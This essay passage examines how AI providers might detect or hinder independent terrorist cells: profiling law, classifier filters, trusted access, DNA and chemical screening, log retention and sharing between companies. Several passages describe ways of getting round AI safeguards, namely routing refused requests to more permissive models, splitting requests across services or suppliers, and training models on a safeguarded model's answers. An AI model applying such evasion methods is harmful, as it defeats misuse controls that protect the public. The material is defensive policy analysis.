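The EU is revising the GDPR, but these protections remain in place for now. Newman (2025) reports in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that the European Commission dropped a change to the treatment of sensitive data from its final proposal. EU governments agreed their own position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data. At that point, they still had to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

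### The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiles

The EU AI Act separately forbids using AI to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". It has applied since 2 February 2025, as *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms.

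The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give examples of what police may and may not do with AI. They may not use it to predict terrorism solely from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status, but they may use it to help investigate two robbery suspects if the police can show that both joined online chat groups for buying weapons.

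The guidelines also discuss group profiles, such as a profile of terrorists built from past cases. Applying one to a particular person counts as profiling. A detector that compared each user with a typical cell member would do this.

The ban probably doesn't apply to AI providers when they look for breaches of their own rules. According to the guidelines, the ban can cover private companies that exercise police powers, act on behalf of the police, or have a legal duty to assess whether customers may commit certain crimes, as banks do for money laundering. It does not cover ordinary business monitoring in which predicting crime is "purely accidental and secondary".

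A system built to predict which users will become terrorists would be harder to defend on that ground, especially if the provider ran it at the request of the police. A new law could also put providers in much the same position as banks if it required them to assess users for signs of terrorism, instead of only reporting clear threats.

These boundaries are still uncertain. The guidelines are not binding, and about a year after the AI Act's bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement of any ban.

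### The United States and the 2025 memorandum

In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches apply mainly to the government. They generally don't stop a private company from reading messages on its own service or closing an account because of the user's politics. The Fourth Amendment can apply if the company searches on the government's behalf. Other laws and the company's privacy promises may also limit what it can do.

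Jonas and Harper doubted that a pattern found by data mining could ever justify investigating a particular person. Taipale replied that in at least six cases the Supreme Court had upheld the use of drug-courier profiles to stop people. He argued that a pattern should be judged by how strongly it points to a crime, not by whether a computer found it. Even by that standard, a flag that is right once in 500 cases justifies little more than further review.

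Government policy can also treat beliefs as warning signs. The White House's *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), a presidential memorandum to federal agencies, lists "common threads" behind what it describes as anti-fascist violence. They include anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and hostility towards people with traditional American views on family, religion and morality. It also orders the Attorney General to issue guidance identifying "recurrent motivations" and other signs common to groups that coordinate political violence.

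The memorandum imposes no duty on AI providers, but it directs the Treasury to give banks guidance on reporting suspicious transactions. The Attorney General followed it on 4 December 2025 with instructions to federal prosecutors, law enforcement agencies and the Justice Department's grantmaking offices, according to the Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum*.

It could still affect providers indirectly. If agents open more investigations into people with the listed beliefs, they may demand more chat records. A provider might also copy the list into its own detector to show that it takes political violence seriously.

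A copied list would be a poor detector. If 5% of the 100 million accounts in the example expressed one of these views, it would flag five million of them. A list framed around anti-fascism would also be poor at identifying the white supremacists who made leaderless resistance famous. The memorandum asserts that political violence "does not emerge organically" and directs investigators to organisers and funders, whom independent cells do not have. The ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) argues more broadly that the policy treats parts of civil society as an internal enemy.

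### Is wider monitoring worth it?

A careful plotter who tells nobody may leave no trace before an attack except in an AI account. The provider already stores the messages, and software can clear nearly all accounts without anyone reading them. Taipale argued that screening in stages removes most people from suspicion early, with relatively little loss of privacy. A provider might reasonably accept 500 reviews to find one cell member if a flag means only that a trained reviewer reads part of an account, though few people would accept 500 police visits for the same result.

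Taipale also warned that rigid bans on a technique may not survive the next catastrophe. If so, limited monitoring with strict oversight might protect privacy for longer than a ban would.

This case depends on whether reviewers can recognise a member. Even if they can, flagging harms people who are not members. Harper (2007) told the Senate that false positives would expose law-abiding Americans to investigation for "entirely lawful and innocent behavior". Jonas and Harper also warned that large collections of sensitive data attract misuse by insiders and outsiders. A provider's list of 100,000 suspected extremists would be such a collection, and a government could demand a copy.

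Sending every flag to the police would make matters worse. OpenAI made just over 200 referrals in three months of 2026, and 100,000 referrals would be roughly 500 times as many. Officers working through them would have less time for warnings from relatives and neighbours.

Critics of profiling also argue that it discourages people from giving such warnings. This is plausible, because someone who believes that the police suspect everyone in a movement may hesitate to report a friend from it, for fear of what will happen to the friend or to other members. The European Commission's guidelines likewise warn that crime prediction may undermine public trust in law enforcement.

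Garfinkel wrote that official pressure had angered environmentalists. When Congress summoned the ELF's spokesman, Craig Rosebraugh, to testify, it provoked a backlash and learned nothing new. One activist was sentenced to more than 22 years for arson that damaged three vehicles, and a left-wing magazine contrasted this with the 10 years a drunk driver received for killing a woman. Garfinkel feared that such treatment would win recruits for the violent fringe, and he urged policymakers not to label animal-rights and environmental organisations terrorists. His examples are evidence of resentment, but he did not measure whether that resentment made people less willing to talk to the police.

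Even a small drop in tips could matter, because members of the public supplied the first clue in 20 of the 68 foiled plots that Strom and colleagues studied. If distrust had silenced one in ten of those people, the police would have lost the first clue in two plots. Monitoring would then have had to expose two other plots to make up for the loss, unless the police had discovered the original two some other way.

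Distrust could also make threats harder for the provider to detect. OpenAI's publicly known referrals mostly concern people who talked openly to ChatGPT about violence. If users expect the company to judge their politics, some may stop confiding in the assistant or move to another service, including a few whose threats reviewers would otherwise have seen. A provider that acts only on threats and preparation, and tells its users so, gives people with radical but peaceful views less reason to leave.

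## What can a provider do without knowing who the cells are?

A provider can make a campaign harder to carry out even if it never finds the people in it. The most direct way is to identify the few steps a harmful project requires and refuse to help anyone with them who has not passed a check.

### Restricting the critical steps

Suppose again that a provider has 100 million accounts, 200 of which belong to cell members. Every member needs help with the same difficult step, 100,000 other users want that help for good reasons, and a filter stops 95% of the people who ask. The filter denies help to about 190 members and about 95,000 innocent users. That is nearly as many innocent people as the detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged, but these users only lose an answer and are not put on a list of suspected extremists.

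The filter checks only the request, so it can work whether or not the members know each other. It may work better against independent cells than against an organised group. Independent cells have nobody to put together work split between them, so each cell has to get past the filter itself. A group needs only one member to get past it, and if ten members each have an independent 5% chance, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will succeed.

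All this assumes the project has a step that is hard to do without the model. Some biological projects have one, but burning cars at a dealership does not, and a provider can't refuse to tell people when a dealership closes. Because most lone attackers choose simple methods, restricting such steps mainly protects against a small number of very harmful projects.

Providers have described such restrictions in most detail for biology, but they restrict other subjects too. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had recently launched classifiers to block requests related to high-yield explosives and weapons development.

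### What a strict filter costs

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one of these filters. A classifier, a smaller AI system, checks requests for biology tasks that could help someone make a weapon. When it finds one, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological skills, instead of Fable 5.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked in this way. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. It then retrained the classifier on rules rewritten with expert advice. In tests, biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%, mostly because people could now ask about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but its announcement doesn't include a figure for how many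 it misses.

Professional scientists gained much less. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

In cybersecurity, a provider can sometimes allow one step of a job and block the next. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the model may look for vulnerabilities in software but may not write exploits, the code that uses a vulnerability to break in. People who defend software constantly need to find vulnerabilities. Some also need to write exploits, because companies hire them to test systems by attacking them. A filter sends requests for exploits to a weaker model, including requests from these testers.

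### Why a classifier cannot judge intent

The same request can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, so a better classifier would not remove this drawback. Two cases in Anthropic's September report illustrate this. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom molecules. The stated aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but the atlas also covered molecules that could paralyse. Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

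The classifier let most of this work through, as intended. Anthropic had built it to keep novices from making known weapons, and these were trained scientists studying new compounds that might become medicines. Anthropic did not claim that either of them meant harm. It concluded that nobody can reliably tell what a user intends in highly technical dual-use research, so a classifier cannot both protect the public and allow the beneficial work. In its view, trusted access is "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities".

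Two cases cannot establish such a general conclusion, but there is a good argument for it. If a vaccine researcher and a poisoner type the same words, no classifier that reads only those words can tell them apart. Similarly, no monitor in Khilar's theory can distinguish a campaign from an innocent group that looks identical. The person typing may not know what the work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

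### Trusted access

Trusted access means giving sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. Anthropic sells the same model to the public as Fable 5.1 and, with looser safeguards, to vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences as Mythos 5.1. A biologist in the life-sciences programme gets help with professional research, but all the other safeguards stay in place.

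OpenAI has similar arrangements. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the company offered its life-sciences models only to selected business customers, which had to be doing legitimate research, working to improve human health and maintaining strong security. For its general models, OpenAI asks organisations for details about themselves and what they plan to do (*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*).

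In the example above, if four in five of the 100,000 legitimate users passed such a check, the number refused help would fall from 95,000 to 19,000. The check would also stop most lone plotters, since few of them could show that they work for a laboratory with proper biosafety controls.

Many honest people could not show that either. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers, yet the programme is open only to select institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organisations. So trusted access works well for a large drug company but poorly for a student, an amateur or a scientist at a small institute abroad.

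Vetting also fails against an insider. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He would have passed almost any check of his employer and purpose. This is one reason to keep records of what trusted users do, as Anthropic recommends.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make and ship DNA from genetic sequences sent in by customers have had a similar problem for years. Those that screen orders compare each sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is. A laboratory with a good reason to want a dangerous sequence may still get it, so the system combines a restricted step with trusted access.

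Screening software seems good at recognising dangerous sequences. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four programs on fragments of harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. Two reliably detected even short fragments, which goes beyond the US screening framework, and upgrades improved the other two. But the study tested only software, so it doesn't show how carefully companies follow up an alarm, or whether screening has ever stopped an attack.

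If a customer divides an order among several suppliers, each supplier sees only its own part. Software that recognises shorter fragments helps, because it is more likely to identify a single part as dangerous. Pooling records would help further, but suppliers have commercial reasons to keep their customers' orders confidential.

A second gap is that some companies don't screen at all. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes a shift from voluntary screening towards legal requirements in the United States, with parallel efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign companies want to sell to American customers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the new US policy currently covers federally funded science, and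 that Congress would have to act to cover the rest.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, aim for more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Because up to a fifth might still not do so, and a plotter needs to find only one, they also want policies and disclosures to make it hard for a bad actor to tell which providers might let an order through.

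AI providers have the same dilemma. Publishing exactly where their filters are weak would help outsiders judge the filters, but it would also help people evade them. Overall error rates would reveal much less about those weaknesses.

### Explosives precursors

EU Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, controls chemicals that can be used to make explosives. Members of the public may not buy certain chemicals above set concentrations, although countries can license some exceptions. A seller who supplies these restricted chemicals to a business must check the buyer's identity and intended use, and keep the record for 18 months. Other listed chemicals remain on open sale, but shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions in either group to a national contact point within 24 hours. A transaction may be suspicious if, for instance, the buyer cannot plausibly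 explain what the chemical is for.

The restriction works like a filter on requests, since it stops any member of the public without a licence, whatever their beliefs. The reporting rule relies on sellers' judgement, and PST found that such reports have exposed some plots. But it is hard to say how many attacks the regulation has prevented, because someone who gives up on a bomb for lack of ingredients leaves little trace, and attackers have been turning to simpler weapons anyway.

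A report is also useless if nobody follows it up. Before Anders Breivik's attacks in 2011, Norwegian customs gave the security service a list of people who had bought from a Polish chemical dealer. The list included Breivik, who had made a small purchase, but the service did not investigate him in time.

Like DNA companies, shops see only their own sales. Under the regulation, sellers report suspicious transactions to the authorities but keep ordinary sales records themselves, so nobody adds up several unremarkable purchases by the same person at different shops.

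This gap matters less for leaderless resistance than one might expect. Pooled records would help catch one buyer who goes to several shops, but would do little to connect ten strangers who each buy for themselves. Each of those strangers, however, has to get everything he needs and risks being refused or reported each time he tries to buy something. If AI companies compared records, they would likewise mainly learn more about one person who uses several assistants.

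### When a movement names its targets

A movement's public statements sometimes point to particular people or places. Garfinkel describes a page on the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty website that listed eight senior people at Huntingdon, the animal-testing company, beneath a bullseye. The page linked to biographies, some with photographs, and to contact details for other companies they worked with.

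A provider could respond to such a page by tightening its rules for a few weeks. For example, its model could refuse to compile the named people's home addresses and daily routines, and reviewers could look at threats against them that would normally fall just below the threshold for review. The provider does not need to know who has read the page, because the rules would apply to a jealous former colleague as well as to an activist.

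Whether this makes the flags more accurate depends on how many other people are asking. Suppose 20,000 people a month normally ask about security at a certain kind of site, and two of them are planning an attack. After a movement calls for attacks on such sites, the number of plotters rises to 20, but news coverage raises the total number of people asking to 60,000. The share of plotters has risen from one in 10,000 to one in 3,000. That may justify refusing a few more requests, but not treating everyone who asks as a suspect.

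Temporarily tightening restrictions would also affect journalists, and protesters planning a lawful boycott. A provider could limit this harm by restricting only help that would serve an attack and by setting an end date in advance. Without an end date, temporary rules tend to become permanent, because nobody wants to be blamed for lifting them just before an attack. No trial of temporary tightening appears to have been published, so its value is a matter of judgement.

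The provider or the police can also warn the likely targets. A dealership that knows of the threat can light its car park, hire a guard and tell staff what to report. These measures work against any cell that targets the dealership. The main benefit of a warning is probably better security at the site, since reports of people scouting a target have rarely exposed a plot.

If the threat is already on a public website, the provider has little to add. It could tell an industry association that questions about its members' security have doubled, but news coverage might have caused the increase. Businesses that receive many such warnings would soon ignore them.

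### Searching the logs after a first attack

After a first attack, investigators know what to look for. They may have the attacker's chats, his manifesto and an unusual detail of his method. A provider can then search its stored conversations for other people who showed an interest in the same things.

Police have used search-engine records in a similar way. After an arson attack killed five people in a Denver house in August 2020, detectives obtained a warrant for Google's records of who had searched for the address in the days before, which led them to three teenagers. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith, but it did not decide whether such a warrant is lawful. The teenagers were friends who acted together, but the method would have worked just as well if they had been strangers, because detectives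 looked for people interested in the house rather than for contact between suspects.

A search of this kind is most useful if it covers the period before the attack became news. Suppose 300 accounts asked about an unusual tactic in the month before the attack, and 300,000 asked in the week after. If each group includes five members of other cells, one in 60 of the earlier accounts belongs to a member, compared with one in 60,000 of the later ones. A provider that has kept the older records can therefore exclude many of the curious but innocent users who make cells hard to find through live monitoring.

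The method would miss anyone who got the idea from the first attack, since that person would have asked only afterwards. It also fails if the first attacker asked only ordinary questions. Even when one match in 60 is right, the other 59 people have done nothing wrong, so a match can justify a closer look at an account but not an arrest.

Anthropic has shown that a provider can search stored activity on a large scale. It searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search for independent cells would have no such institutions to start from, so it would have to start from the content of the first attack.

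### How much a provider has to keep

These measures need very different amounts of stored data.

| Measure | What the provider has to keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting a step | Nothing, if software checks each request as it arrives | No storage needed |
| Trusted access | Each user's identity and stated purpose, and a log of use | While the access lasts, and some time after |
| Temporary tightening | Nothing about past requests, unless reviewers need the context | Days or weeks |
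| Warning a target | Nothing about users, if the threat is public | No storage needed |
| Search after an attack | The text of everybody's past requests | As long as plots take to prepare |
| Exchange between companies | Flagged cases, and ordinary logs in which to look for a match | Until the other company's warning arrives |

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering business customers zero data retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires the company to keep these customers' requests and answers for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Staff cannot read the material by default. A few approved reviewers can open it, for example after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the material after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the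 law requires the company to keep it.

Thirty days would often be too short for a search after an attack. The man at the car dealership asked his questions over six weeks. If he attacked on the last day and the search began the next morning, a 30-day log would be missing the first 12 days, probably including his interest in an earlier fire. (The rule does not apply to consumer accounts like his, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.) Keeping everything for a year would cover most plots, but it would create a much larger store of private conversations that thieves could steal or governments could demand.

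Banks and other regulated businesses objected even to 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the customer keeps the logs in its own cloud storage and Anthropic's software scans them for serious misuse. Flags go to the customer, whose staff can review them. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

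This protects confidentiality and works well against a stolen password or one dishonest employee. But if two strangers at different companies worked towards the same attack, each company's reviewers would see only their own employee.

Even when Anthropic stores no content, it keeps the results of its safety classifiers. An investigator could use these results to find accounts that had triggered a classifier, but not to search for a detail that seemed harmless until the first attack, because the text of the conversations would be gone.

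### Telling other companies

A provider can share what it learns with other providers. The studio behind the fake dating apps used Claude for its invented people, another model to suggest replies to its human workers, and a third to make pictures. Anthropic gave the relevant details to the other AI companies. It also says it shared findings about weapons developers with other companies when the developers used several platforms.

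Payment details and internet addresses help companies recognise an operator, but would not lead them from one independent cell to the next. But a company that discovers a new manual or an unusual tactic can describe it to other companies without naming any user. Each company can then update its filters and search its logs.

Exchanging the names of flagged users would help companies detect a person who divides his questions among several assistants, but it would also spread mistakes. If only one flag in 500 is right and companies pass on every flag, 499 innocent people could lose access to all the main services for every plotter who does. Companies should therefore share names only after a reviewer has found a credible threat, and then mainly with the police.

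Delay also leaves fewer records to search. If one company needs ten days after an attack to work out what to look for, another company that keeps logs for 30 days will have only 20 days of records from before the attack.

### Models beyond a provider's reach

These measures cannot control a model that runs on the user's own computer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download and run it. The developer can test the model before release and leave dangerous material out of its training. After release, the developer sees no requests, keeps no logs and cannot ban anyone. It also cannot tighten the rules after an attack, because people can keep using the copies they already have.

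Some of the users described in Anthropic's September report already had alternatives to Claude. A Chinese defence researcher building electronic warfare software ran another model on an internal network alongside Claude. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write missile guidance software had also built an offline simulation toolkit, so Anthropic's bans could not take it away. Anthropic adds that its safeguards do not carry over when another company trains a model on Claude's answers.

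Using several providers has a similar effect. When the platform that gave life-science researchers covert access to Claude received requests that Claude would refuse, it sent them to a more permissive model from another company. A strict filter at one company may therefore just move a request elsewhere. The filter is still useful if the other model is less capable, because the plotter gets worse help, but only until the permissive models catch up.

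This is a good reason to control materials as well as information. A DNA company can screen an order, and a shop can refuse to sell a restricted chemical, no matter which model the buyer consulted.

### Violence as a public health problem

Garfinkel proposed a broader approach that does not depend on which tools people use. He thought treating leaderless violence as a public health problem might work better than the usual methods against crime and terrorism. To him, the attackers seemed to act out of anger, frustration and, in some cases of Islamic terrorism, humiliation, so he doubted that very long prison sentences would deter them.

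He did not set out a full programme, but some of his recommendations suggest what he had in mind. He recommended that governments bring groups that want change without violence into the debate on animal testing and the environment, so that people with a grievance have another way to act on it. He also suggested publicising the harm that attacks do to bystanders. Activists in the ELF and in the campaign against the animal-testing company appeared to take pride in hitting only their chosen targets, and he thought that evidence that they also harmed others might deter them.

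An AI provider could help discourage attacks without identifying anyone. If a user is furious about large cars and asks what he can do, the assistant can help him write to his council or find a lawful campaign. If he asks whether burning an empty building is safe, it can tell him about the risk to firefighters and neighbours. But an assistant that lectured every angry user would drive people away, and a company with hundreds of millions of users should be wary of steering their politics. It is safer to offer such help when the user asks for it.

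Garfinkel did not test any of this, and testing it would be difficult because attacks are so rare. If a country had eight attacks one year and four the next, chance alone could easily explain the drop.

He also expected leaderless resistance to be unstable. Successful attackers attract admirers, who form fan clubs and support groups, and the movement gradually acquires the contacts it was meant to avoid. Investigators can then go back to tracing who knows whom.
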